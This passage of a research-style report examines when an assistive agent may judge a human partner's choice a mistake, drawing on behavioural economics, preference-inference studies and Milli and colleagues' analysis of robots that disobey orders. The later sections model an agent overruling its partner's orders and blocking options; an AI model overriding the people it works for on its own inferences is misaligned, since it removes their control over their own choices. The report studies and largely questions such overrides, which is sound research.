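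Sugden also objects that approval after a nudge may not last. A patient who agrees to an operation because the doctor stressed its benefits may regret it after reading a website that stresses the risks. Similarly, a partner who says after one round that they are glad the agent moved them to onions may feel that way only because they are looking at a high score.

### The rational self inside the person

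Infante and colleagues argue that proposals of this kind implicitly treat a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. On this view, the inner agent has consistent preferences, which the shell distorts through inattention, ignorance or weak will. An economist who corrects for the distortions should recover those preferences. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, and they see no evidence that the inner agent exists.

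They test the assumption by imagining a version of Joe with perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. This improved Joe has the same feelings as the ordinary one, including an inclination towards whichever dish is at the front. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he can't work out by logic how to weigh one against the other. If his reasoning leaves the question open, he breaks no rule by following his inclination, so he too may take cake on one day and fruit on another. If he were required to have a fixed ranking, he would have to invent one, and there would be little reason to attribute it to the ordinary Joe.

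The philosopher Daniel Hausman answered that we can often tell what matters most to someone without imagining an inner agent. He argued that if Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he prefers fruit. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply that regret also depends on context. Joe regrets the cake when he sees his waistline in the mirror. If he had arrived at the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking him which mood represents his true self does not help, because his answer may depend on his mood when asked.

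Other philosophers have defended parts of the project. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purification needs no inner agent if it appeals to structural rationality, meaning how well a person's attitudes fit together, rather than to how the person reasons. Thoma (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives the critique once economists rethink why they want to avoid paternalism. This seems right at least for Joe's lunch, since Bernheim and Rangel do not claim to know whether cake or fruit is better for him.

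Sugden's alternative, which he defends in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, gives priority to people's opportunities over their welfare. An agent that followed it would bring onions within the partner's reach and leave the tomatoes where they were.

The critique also has a limit, which its authors acknowledge. When energy companies sell the same energy at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has plausibly made a mistake, because nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. A partner who cares only about points and misjudges how many a choice will lose is in a similar position. A partner who weighs points against the pleasure of cooking is more like Joe.

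### One slice of cake

Whether an act counts as a mistake depends on the standard used. In each column below, Joe takes the cake from the front of the counter, but the background differs.

| Standard | He knows the facts and weighs health against pleasure differently each day | He wants fewer calories and overlooked the label | He has resolved to avoid cake and cannot resist it |
|---|---|---|---|
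| Revealed preference | No mistake | No mistake | No mistake |
| Bernheim and Rangel | No mistake; fruit is acceptable too | Mistake, if he takes fruit whenever he reads the label | No mistake, unless an impairment stops him acting as he wishes |
| Kőszegi and Rabin | No mistake shown | Mistake, if a bet shows that he underestimates the calories | Mistaken forecast, if he bet that he would take fruit |
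| "As judged by themselves" | No single answer if he is content with either | Mistake | Mistake |
| Sugden and co-authors | No mistake | Mistake, if he would want fruit in any context | Mistake, if his wish to abstain is constant |

All the standards except revealed preference give largely the same answer about the overlooked label, and the same reasoning applies to a partner who has misread a price. Their answers differ most on the broken resolution, where Joe knows all the relevant facts.

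None of these standards refers to anyone's score. An agent that treats choosing tomatoes as a mistake because they earn fewer points is therefore applying a different standard, unless its partner wants only points.

### When a partner's objective is legitimate

A partner may pursue their own goal without error and still let the team down. Infante and colleagues set aside nudges against littering or late tax payment for this reason. People who litter obstruct a public goal, but they do not seem to be mistaken about their own interests. A partner who practises the tomato recipe during a ten-minute round, losing 100 points, may be doing something similar. The agent might have good reason to steer this partner, but the reason would have to be what the partner owes the team, since it would be wrong to call the practice a mistake.

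Prior agreement is one possible ground for calling a choice a mistake. If the partner agreed to earn as many points as possible, the agent can judge their play by a goal they accepted. Sunstein calls a satellite navigation device paternalistic about means, because it is supposed to find the best route to a destination that the driver picks. Sugden answers that hired expertise is not paternalism, or the word would lose its meaning. On either view, the directions are welcome because the driver chose the destination. A partner whom a researcher has placed in a kitchen with a score on the screen may never have chosen to maximize that score.

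Agreeing to a shared goal does not mean agreeing to every method of reaching it. Someone who agreed to play for points, for example, has not agreed to let the agent block the crate. People can also change their minds. If the partner says halfway through that they would now rather practise, the earlier agreement still matters if a teammate relied on it, but much less if nobody did.

The effect on other people is a separate consideration. *As Judged by Themselves* (Sunstein, 2016) applies its test to cases in which only the chooser's welfare is at stake, and notes that many nudges aim to reduce harm to others. Suppose two human cooks and an agent share the kitchen, and each person earns ten cents per point. If one cook practises the tomato recipe, the other loses $10. If the agent is the only teammate, the human partner alone bears the loss, unless someone else is waiting for the soup. A lower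 score does harm only when a person is worse off because of it, and the phrase "bad for the team" obscures whether anyone besides the chooser is.

A choice that causes someone else a loss is not always a mistake. The second cook has a stronger complaint if both cooks promised to play for the bonus than if the bonus depended on a favour. A small loss may also be justified if it lets a colleague learn something.

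Whether a choice is a mistake can depend on the person's role. If two kitchen workers both make tomato soup, a trainee whom the head chef told to practise it is doing the job, while a cook whom the chef told to make onion soup is neglecting it. Authority also has limits. An employer may decide which soup to cook but has a much weaker claim to make a worker with a sore wrist lift the heavier crate.

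The agent has only the authority it was given by someone with the right to give it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper about people's interactions with language models, distinguishes appropriate reliance on an assistant from the authority a user grants it. A partner may rely on the agent to bring onions without letting it decide what goes in the pot. The paper also argues that having the final say on whether to use an AI's output does not by itself give the user control over the action that follows.

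An objective may be legitimate even if the task reward omits it. Rees-Jones (2024) explains in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* that economists sometimes exclude real preferences from their measure of welfare because they judge them irrelevant. Such an exclusion depends on a judgement that others can dispute. A designer who never thought about recipe practice has made no judgement about it, so its absence from the reward does not show whether the partner may pursue it.

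A choice may also be suspect because the person lacks competence. Bernheim and Rangel allow that this may be true of most or all choices by people with severe dementia, and perhaps of those by young children. They suggest replacing such choices with those of similar people whose decision-making is sound. Infante and colleagues point out that a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate is not correcting a mistake, because the child really does want the chocolate and would enjoy it. The parent's justification is responsibility for someone who cannot yet weigh the consequences.

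Poor play is weak evidence of this kind of incompetence. A beginner who burns every soup may still know that they want to learn the tomato recipe. The agent may have good reason to doubt the beginner's technique, but that is no reason to doubt their goal.

### Paternalism by AI systems

Recent writing on AI extends these arguments to systems that advise or act for people. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to help people flourish but recognise that this could become paternalistic, especially if a system pushes users towards a narrow set of undisclosed values. They distinguish consented guidance, in which a user authorises a system to help them act in line with their own deeper goals, from imposition, in which others define those goals. Under this proposal, one user could choose a system that simply follows instructions, and another could choose one that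 holds them to a long-term plan. In the kitchen, a partner could ask the agent before the round to keep them on onions, much as the gambler presses the button.

Consent requires more than going along with the system. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with a language model for signs that it might be displacing people's own decisions. In the most severe cases, users asked for complete scripts and plans and appeared to accept them with little deliberation. Users pushed back less often than they accepted. An agent that counts every unopposed correction as approved would therefore overestimate how often its partners agree with it.

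*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) objects to nudging as a model for AI. Critics of defaults can complain that people recover their full choice only by making the effort to consider the form. The paper proposes that AI instead help people work out what is true, so that their judgements remain their own. For the partner who has misread the price, this favours stating the price over arranging the kitchen so that onions are easier to reach.

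*Behavior Latticing* (2026) also favours open suggestions. It describes a system that infers people's motives from their recorded activity and acts on what it infers. The paper warns that AI output often sounds authoritative, which hides the subjective judgements behind it, and suggests letting users edit what the system proposes. A partner who reads "onion soup earns twice as much per minute" can reply that they are practising, but one who finds the tomato crate blocked must first work out whether the agent meant to block it.

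## Tests of software that infers goals from people who err

Behaviour alone cannot show whether someone made a mistake or has a different preference, so any program that tries to tell the two apart must assume something about how people err. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers tested several such assumptions, mostly on simulated people. Because the researchers had set these people's goals, they could check whether the program inferred them correctly. The few studies with real people were small.

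### Inferring a preference and a bias together

One approach is to list the errors a person might make and infer from the data which ones they make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and temptation. They modeled temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1 ÷ (1 + kd) of its full value. The number k sets how impatient the person is.

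In their example, someone walking through a small grid town to a vegetarian cafe passes a donut shop and goes in. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a donut gives 10 points of pleasure at once and takes away 6 one step later, while the cafe is worth 8. The donut shop is five steps from home, the cafe is seven, and k is 1.

| Where the person is | Value of the donut | Value of the cafe |
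|---|---|---|
| At home | 10 ÷ 6 − 6 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.8 | 8 ÷ 8 = 1 |
| At the door of the donut shop | 10 − 6 ÷ 2 = 7 | 8 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.7 |

A person leaves home for a cafe but changes their mind at the door of a shop on the way. Evans and colleagues call someone who does not foresee this "naive". A "sophisticated" person foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The program tests many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random noise. For each one, it calculates how probable the observed walk would be, then applies Bayes' rule. If the walk ends in the donut shop, the program infers that the person either acts almost at random or is naive and likes the cafe somewhat better. If the person takes the longer route past a closed noodle shop, another possible explanation is that they wanted noodles and falsely believed the shop was open.

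In the most telling test, the person goes to the donut shop twice and once takes the longer route to the cafe. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the person prefers donuts. But Evans and colleagues' program gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with people's judgements. A group of 120 people, who had already seen the walker choose the cafe, gave their highest ratings to explanations about temptation. Another 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program ranked these explanations in much the same way. In a third test, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% of them thought the walker preferred the cafe. The margin of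 error was 7 percentage points, so this result is compatible with an even split. Agreement with human judges is an indirect test, since the walker was a drawing with no true preference to check, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

The method depends on the list of possible errors including the one the person makes. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans simulated someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. A program that treats all errors as random noise is very confident by the sixth day that the person does not care about the task. A program that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident of this. An agent using the noise-only program would have no reason to remind the person of the deadline, so it would miss the chance to correct the error.

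More data may not expose such a fault. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A program that infers that the person enjoys boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A program that infers the right goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it could easily predict less accurately.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that infers goals while allowing for mistaken goals, plans and actions. In one experiment, 27 people watched a simulated agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it stacked "paer", both the people and the program inferred that it had misspelled "pear". A noisily rational model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". In a second experiment, 18 people watched an agent in a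 maze use up its keys and lock itself out of reach of the gem it wanted, but they still identified the right gem. The program's inferences correlated with people's at 0.86 in the spelling experiment and 0.87 in the maze.

Both the people and the program knew the possible goals in advance. If the agent had wanted to spell a word that was not on the list, it would have looked like a bad speller. A partner with an unlisted side goal looks incompetent for the same reason. The participants were also better at recognising goals than at diagnosing errors. In the spelling experiment, 70% noticed when there was a mistake, but they correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time. An agent that matches human judgement may therefore still choose the wrong kind of help.

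### Learning what a person believes about the controls

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume a single kind of error, in which the person is wrong about what the controls do but acts almost optimally given that belief. Their program infers the belief from how the person performs tasks with known goals, so it can attribute any systematic departure from optimal action to the belief.

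The program searches for the version of the game's physics in which the person's observed actions make the most sense. When it later assists them, it works out where they expected each button press to lead and performs the action that actually leads there.

The program needs more than one training task to infer what a person believes each button does. If the person always heads for the same target, the program can explain any action by supposing that the person thinks every button leads there. Tasks with different targets rule this out. In a simulated grid with 49 possible targets, the program recovered the simulated person's beliefs more accurately as it saw more tasks. It was most accurate when that person confused the buttons in the same way everywhere on the grid.

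Reddy and colleagues also tried to infer unknown goals from these mistaken moves. A standard method that assumed people's beliefs were correct failed. A method that learned goals and beliefs together beat random play but did much worse than one that first learned the beliefs from tasks with known goals.

They then tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. People played as if the game ran more slowly than it did, which is consistent with underestimating gravity. With assistance, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

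These results show that the assistance works, but they are weaker evidence that the program identified a false belief. Assistance cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which could make the game easier regardless of what people believed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the true physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding. This distinction hardly matters for landing a spacecraft, where the same help serves players who misunderstand the physics and those who simplify it, but it matters in the tomato kitchen, where telling a partner the price does nothing if they already know it.

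After training, the method infers only where the player is trying to go next, so it could also help a partner with an unusual goal, such as hovering instead of landing. During training, however, it assumes that everyone is trying to land. If a player spent those rounds practising stunts, it would attribute the stunts to a false belief about the controls.

### Learning the error from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) asked whether a program could learn how people err without being given a list of errors. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, which turns a reward into behaviour, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce what a person did.

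To infer goals from people who err, the program must assume that they plan in the same way across similar tasks, and it needs some independent information about how well they plan. One version of the method is given people's goals in some of the tasks. The other is given none of the goals but assumes that people are close to optimal, so the researchers first train its network to plan well.

The tests used 12 types of simulated people in mazes of 14 by 14 squares. Six chose without noise. One of these was unbiased, and the other five were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident. The remaining six were noisy versions of the first six. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. The score is the reward that an optimal planner earns when it pursues the inferred goals, as a percentage of the most it could earn.

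| Method | Unbiased, no noise | Unbiased, noisy | Naive, noisy | Average over all 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes optimal behaviour | 87.3 | 8.5 | 52.8 | 67.0 |
| Network assumes noisy rationality | 73.9 | 90.7 | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| Network learns the planner, some goals known | 86.9 | 91.4 | 98.5 | 89.5 |
| Network learns the planner, no goals known | 88.5 | 91.3 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner in place of the network | 98.1 | 8.7 | 47.7 | 71.9 |

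Learning the planner scored higher on average than assuming one, but Shah and colleagues considered the gain small because a neural network only approximates planning. For the unbiased person without noise, exact planning scored 98.1% and the network that learned from known goals scored 86.9%. The approximation therefore lowered the score by about 11 points even when there was no bias to learn, and Shah and colleagues judged that this loss outweighed the benefit.

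Their full results are more mixed. The exact planner scored between 87.5% and 98.9% for all six types without noise, but very poorly for some of the noisy ones. Averaged over all 12 types, it scored well below the learned planners. The maze may also be an easy test of bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that a person who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, and that knowing its location is almost enough for a high score.

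The presumption of competence was essential when no goals were known. Without the initial training in good planning, average scores fell to between −3.9% and 2.6%. But an agent that presumes competence tends to explain a departure from good play as a preference, so it risks missing real errors.

### How wrong the error model can be

An agent that assumes the wrong model of its partner's errors can end up worse informed than if it had never watched the partner. *Human irrationality* reports this result for simulated people with a systematic bias. When the agent assumed noisy rationality, its conclusions could be further from the truth than its prior, the probabilities it gave to each possible reward before it saw any behaviour.

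An agent with the right error model can learn more about a partner's goals from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour. In the tomato kitchen, suppose the partner either cares only about points or enjoys each tomato soup as much as 15 extra points. A rational partner makes ten onion soups in either case, so the agent learns nothing about the partner's taste. The ten onion soups are worth 200, while five tomato soups are worth at most 5 × 35 = 175.

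Now suppose the partner overlooks the cooking time and compares single soups, choosing onions in a tie. They make onion soup if they care only about points and tomato soup if they enjoy it. An agent that accounts for the oversight can infer from the first tomato that the partner enjoys tomato soup. It can also infer that choosing tomatoes is a mistake, because the partner would be 25 points better off with onions even after counting the enjoyment. An agent that assumed optimal play would conclude that tomato soup was worth at least 40 points to the partner, and would leave the mistake uncorrected.

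*Human irrationality* reports the same effect in a simulation of a driver merging between two cars. The agent must infer which of four rewards the driver has, so the right one has a 25% probability by chance. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the agent's typical probability for the right reward stayed at 25%, because the driver merged in the same way under all four. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, that probability rose to 50%, because a short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, which let the agent infer the preference.

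The error model need not be perfect. In many of the simulations, an agent that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. An agent could do better even if it assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. But an agent needed a precise model of the irrationality to learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They represented the reward as one or more numbers and measured the reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred numbers.

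In the worst case, a small error in an agent's model of a person can lead to a large error in the reward it infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove this for actions that vary continuously, as steering angles do. For any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the agent's model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half of the largest possible, so it has no upper limit if the possible rewards have none. To construct this person, they take the agent's model and, for one particular reward, add a tall, very narrow spike of probability at exactly the actions the agent saw. The spike is too narrow to change the person's overall behaviour much, but it makes that reward the best explanation of the data. They consider such a person unlikely to exist, because the bias would have to fall on precisely the observed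 actions.

They also give a condition that limits the damage. As a reward grows, the probability of each action must change smoothly, and an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. The technical term is strong log-concavity, and a number c measures how strongly it holds. The bound is then:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between the person and the model

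The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and halving it halves the bound. If the model predicts that the partner will take tomatoes 50% of the time and the partner takes them 57% of the time, the divergence is about 0.01.

How useful this is depends on c. Suppose a noisily rational partner with β = 1 chooses between onions and tomatoes, and the agent is inferring how much the partner values tomato soup. If p is the chance that the partner chooses tomatoes, c is the smallest value of p × (1 − p) over the rewards the agent considers possible.

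| Range of p the agent considers possible | c | Bound on the squared error when the divergence is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 90% | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 1% to 99% | 0.0099 | 2.0 |

The guarantee weakens as the partner's choices become more predictable. Someone who takes tomatoes 99% of the time clearly prefers them, but a small change in that percentage corresponds to a large change in how much they like them.

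The condition can also fail in ordinary settings. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when the reward is low or high, but not in between. They also assume that enough data would determine the reward uniquely if the agent had the right model of the person, so the bound does not help when a false belief and a taste predict the same choices.

The researchers tested the relationship on simulated biases and on Lunar Lander recordings from 10 people. They trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated its behaviour as that of the true human. As they moved the agent's assumed model from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. The unknown reward was a single number, the horizontal position of the landing pad. The test gives little evidence about cases in which the agent's list of goals omits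 the one that matters.

### Options the partner does not have

An agent can model a person's decisions well and still be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who wants peanuts. The shop sells an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plain pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

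A person's choice set is the set of options they actually choose from. The shopper's contained only one pack, because they overlooked the other. A partner who cannot reach the onions also has a smaller choice set than the agent thinks, which is the formal way to describe an unmodelled constraint. The agent makes the same faulty inference in both cases, but the right response differs. The shopper made a mistake by their own standards and would benefit from hearing about the cheaper pack, while the partner made no mistake and needs someone to carry the onions over.

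Suppose the partner values onion soup at 2, tomato soup at 1 and standing idle at 0, and β is 3. The partner cannot reach the onions and takes a tomato. The agent initially gives equal probability to this preference and to the reverse, in which the partner values tomato soup at 2 and onion soup at 1.

| Options the agent thinks the partner has | P(prefers tomatoes) after one tomato |
|---|---|
| Tomatoes or standing idle (correct) | 51% |
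| Onions or tomatoes | 95% |
| Onions, tomatoes or standing idle | 95% |

With the correct options, the agent learns almost nothing about onions, as it should, but with the wrong ones it becomes 95% sure of the opposite of the truth after one tomato and 99.8% sure after two.

Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in four grids with patches of lava, which the simulated person wanted to avoid. They gave the person and the robot different sets of possible routes, and tested 24 cases of each kind of mismatch. Regret is the reward lost because the robot had the wrong set, so a negative value means the mismatch happened to help.

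| Does the person have the best option? | The robot's set compared with the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person lacks | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person lacks | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

When the person could take the best route, the software did little harm on average by assuming the wrong set of options. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same option from the true set as from the assumed one, and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped.

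The harm was greatest when the person lacked the best option and the robot also left out some of the bad options the person did have. In one such case, every route open to the person was long and full of lava, and they took the least bad one. The robot assumed they could choose between that route and several shorter ones with less lava. Since they seemed to have picked the worst, it concluded that they wanted long journeys through lava. The average regret of 2.059 depends heavily on a few cases like this. The median was zero for every kind of mismatch, and the largest regret was 24.7.

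Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of options, so that it rarely leaves out something the person could have done. In the kitchen this would not be enough, since the agent remains 95% sure of the wrong preference even when the set includes standing idle. They also suggest checking the set with the person. An agent could ask whether the partner can reach the onions, or bring some over and see whether the partner uses them.

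The agent can detect the mismatch only if the person does something it had treated as impossible. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot then fall back on a safe default behaviour. A partner who takes a tomato because the onions are out of reach never triggers this fallback, because the agent already counted tomatoes as an option.

### Tests of language models in 2025 and 2026

The earlier programs needed either a researcher to specify the possible errors or thousands of demonstrations to learn from. A language model might supply some of this knowledge from its training on human writing. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses one to propose what a person might prefer and to estimate how likely each action would be under each preference, then combines the estimates with Bayes' rule. In the test, which resembles the walk to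 the cafe, the model sees which restaurants are open and which one the person heads for, but it does not have to consider whether the person is mistaken.

Inferring preferences is difficult even without that complication. *CUPID* (2025) tested whether language models could use earlier conversations to infer what a user would want in a new request. The F1 score falls when a model misses preferences or invents them. No model scored above 60%, and most scored below 50%. Scores rose by 20 to 30 points when the models saw only the relevant conversations, so much of the difficulty was in finding the evidence. The test used models from mid-2025, and the best current ones are considerably stronger.

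In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told language models which priorities to follow in a game, then tried to recover those priorities from their play. A statistical model that estimated both the priorities and the imperfections in the decisions predicted new choices better than one that estimated the priorities alone. This supports estimating the two together, as Evans and colleagues did. However, Christiano's argument about a complete record of behaviour implies that better prediction does not prove that the division between preference and error is correct.

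The test closest to the misread price problem is *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026). Its users, such as a customer talking to a banking chatbot, have false beliefs about what the system can do, so they ask for something that does not serve their real goal. The researchers gave four language models descriptions of the system and the user's beliefs, then tested whether the models would notice the mismatch and ask questions that brought out the real goal. They observe that language models often answer immediately when they should ask a question first. A kitchen agent would have a harder task, since nobody would give it a description of its partner's beliefs.

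*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) found the opposite tendency. It tested whether models can tell when the preferences they have been given are enough to act on and when they need to intervene first. Two of the models, Astra and Claude, recognised most of the cases that called for intervention, but often failed to act when they already had enough information. These failures made up 303 of Astra's 321 wrong or unreadable decisions and 468 of Claude's 551. The two papers may differ because of their set-ups, since a model is more likely to consider intervening when it has to decide whether intervention is needed than when it simply receives a request. A kitchen agent with this tendency would rarely override its partner by mistake, but it would keep interrupting someone whose wishes were already clear.

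## Models of when to correct a partner and when to defer

An agent that is unsure whether its partner is making a mistake must choose between correcting the partner, deferring and asking. Decision theory gives a simple rule for this choice if the agent can estimate how likely a mistake is and how much each outcome matters to the partner.

### The correction threshold

Let p be the probability that the partner's action is an error by the partner's own objective. A right correction gains the partner g, a false correction costs the partner l, and deferring counts as 0. The expected value of correcting is then

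p × g − (1 − p) × l

Correcting a partner has an expected gain above zero only if p, the probability that the correction is right, is greater than l ÷ (g + l), where g is the gain from a right correction and l is the loss from a false one. If g is 10 and l is 30, the threshold is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75.

Suppose asking lowers the payoff by 1, because it interrupts the partner, and the partner answers truthfully. The agent then corrects only real errors, so asking is worth 10p − 1.

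| p | Correct | Defer | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −28 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.98 | 9.2 | 0 | 8.8 |

At p = 0.8, correcting is better than deferring, but asking is better still because it removes a 20% chance of losing 30. With these numbers, asking is best when p is between 0.1 and about 0.97.

Doctors face the same choice when they are unsure of a diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic rule, which is to treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. With B = 10 and H = 30, this threshold is again 0.75. The paper also adds a weight for how much the patient minds the harm compared with the benefit. In the kitchen, doubling the weight on a false correction would raise the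 threshold to about 0.86. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds the option of a diagnostic test, which corresponds to the question in the kitchen. It derives one threshold above which the test is worthwhile and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing.

The rule depends on accurate values for p, the gain and the loss. The impossibility proofs show that p cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. The gain and loss must reflect the partner's objective. An agent that measures both by the task reward will correct every departure, however small p is, because even correcting a partner who made no mistake raises the score.

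The value of asking depends on whether the partner can recognise the error. A partner who has misread how many points tomato soup earns may sincerely say that they meant to take the tomatoes. If half of all mistaken partners answer this way, asking at p = 0.8 is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 3. If more than about 63% do, the agent would do better to correct without asking. Asking the partner how many points the soup earns would avoid some of this problem.

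Software designers have used the same reasoning. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that reads an incoming email and estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and the likely benefits and drawbacks of each option, it does nothing, asks the user, or opens the calendar and fills in an appointment. If it cannot identify the day, it shows the whole week instead of guessing.

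Horvitz recommends this kind of partial help when a program is unsure of a user's goal. A kitchen agent could likewise set an onion down beside its partner instead of blocking the tomatoes. Let p be the probability that the partner is mistaken. If setting down the onion gains 6 when the partner is mistaken and loses 3 otherwise, the threshold for acting falls to p = 1/3. At p = 0.7, setting down the onion has an expected value of 3.3, compared with −2 for blocking. Experiments are needed to find out how people respond to suggestions.

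### Why an ideal agent sometimes disobeys

The threshold applies to a single decision. An agent that works with the same partner for longer can learn from each choice and use that to judge the next one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this as a series of rounds in which the person orders an action and the robot either carries it out or does something else.

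The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as how many points a soup earns and how it tastes. The person knows the weights, while the robot must infer them from the orders. Both try to maximize the reward, but the person is only noisily rational. To simplify the analysis, Milli and colleagues assume that the robot's actions in one round don't affect the next.

The autonomy advantage is the extra reward that a robot expects to earn by choosing for itself instead of always obeying. A robot that carries out every order has an advantage of zero, so any positive advantage requires some disobedience.

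Their main theorem is that an ideal robot never has a negative advantage. After each order, this robot updates its probabilities for the weights by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Since it can always pick the ordered action, the action it chooses must have at least as high an expected reward. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the robot can find this action using the average of the weights it considers possible.

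They also prove that the ideal robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person never errs, the latest order is the best action under every set of weights that fits their orders, so the robot follows it. If the person does err, a robot that gave the true weights some probability at the start eventually learns them and can recognise the bad orders.

A small example shows how obedience changes with experience. Each round, the partner orders onion or tomato soup. One soup is worth 1 more to the partner than the other, and the agent initially thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. With β = 1, the partner orders the better soup 73% of the time. If the first order is for tomato soup, the agent becomes 73% sure that the partner prefers it, and obeys. If the partner orders onion soup nine times and then tomato, the odds that they prefer onion are still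 about 3,000 to 1, so the agent disobeys and makes onion soup, expecting to gain about 1 by doing so.

In the long run, this agent gains about 0.27 per round over an obedient one, because 27% of the orders are mistakes. If β were 3, only 5% would be mistakes, and the advantage would shrink to about 0.05. The agent can gain more from a less rational partner, but it learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence of what that partner wants.

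Milli and colleagues divide values by β, while this report multiplies values by it, so the β of 2 in their simulations corresponds to 0.5 here. The simulated person chose among 10 actions with 10 features. The robot's advantage rose towards its maximum as it obeyed less, and by the end it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

These simulations used a robot that ignores prior probabilities and adopts the weights that make the orders it has seen most likely (the maximum likelihood estimate). This robot is not ideal, but it has two useful properties. First, it follows the first order if any weights could make that order the best action, as long as the designer caps the size of the weights at a large enough number. The ideal robot may refuse the same order because its prior favors a different action. Second, a wrong value of β doesn't change what the maximum likelihood robot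 does, because it rescales all the inferred weights equally and the ranking of actions stays the same. A wrong value can change the ideal robot's choices, because β determines how much the orders count against the prior.

### Missing and extra features

The theorem about the ideal robot assumes that the robot knows every feature the person cares about. When Milli and colleagues removed some features from the robot's model, it disobeyed more than it should have, and its advantage could become negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that simply obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the right model, but it still eventually reached the maximum advantage.

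In an extension of the onion example, a guest who cannot eat onions sits down after nine orders for onion soup, and the partner orders tomato soup. If the agent's model has no feature for the guest, the agent cannot distinguish this order from the tenth order in the original example, so it overrules it. It will do this whenever the guest comes, because it can explain these orders only as slips.

Suppose the agent now has a feature for the guest's presence and considers it equally likely that the guest makes no difference or makes tomato soup worth 2 more. In the second case, tomatoes are the better choice by 1, and the partner would order them 73% of the time, compared with 27% in the first case. After the partner orders tomatoes, the agent is therefore 73% sure that the guest matters, so it obeys.

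If the guest could eat onions and the order was a slip, the extra feature would make the agent miss a correction. But the agent would learn from further orders that the guest makes no difference, and it would stop giving the feature any weight. An agent with too many features therefore tends to miss corrections early on, while one that lacks a feature has no weight to adjust and may go on making false corrections indefinitely. For this reason, Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards the more complex model.

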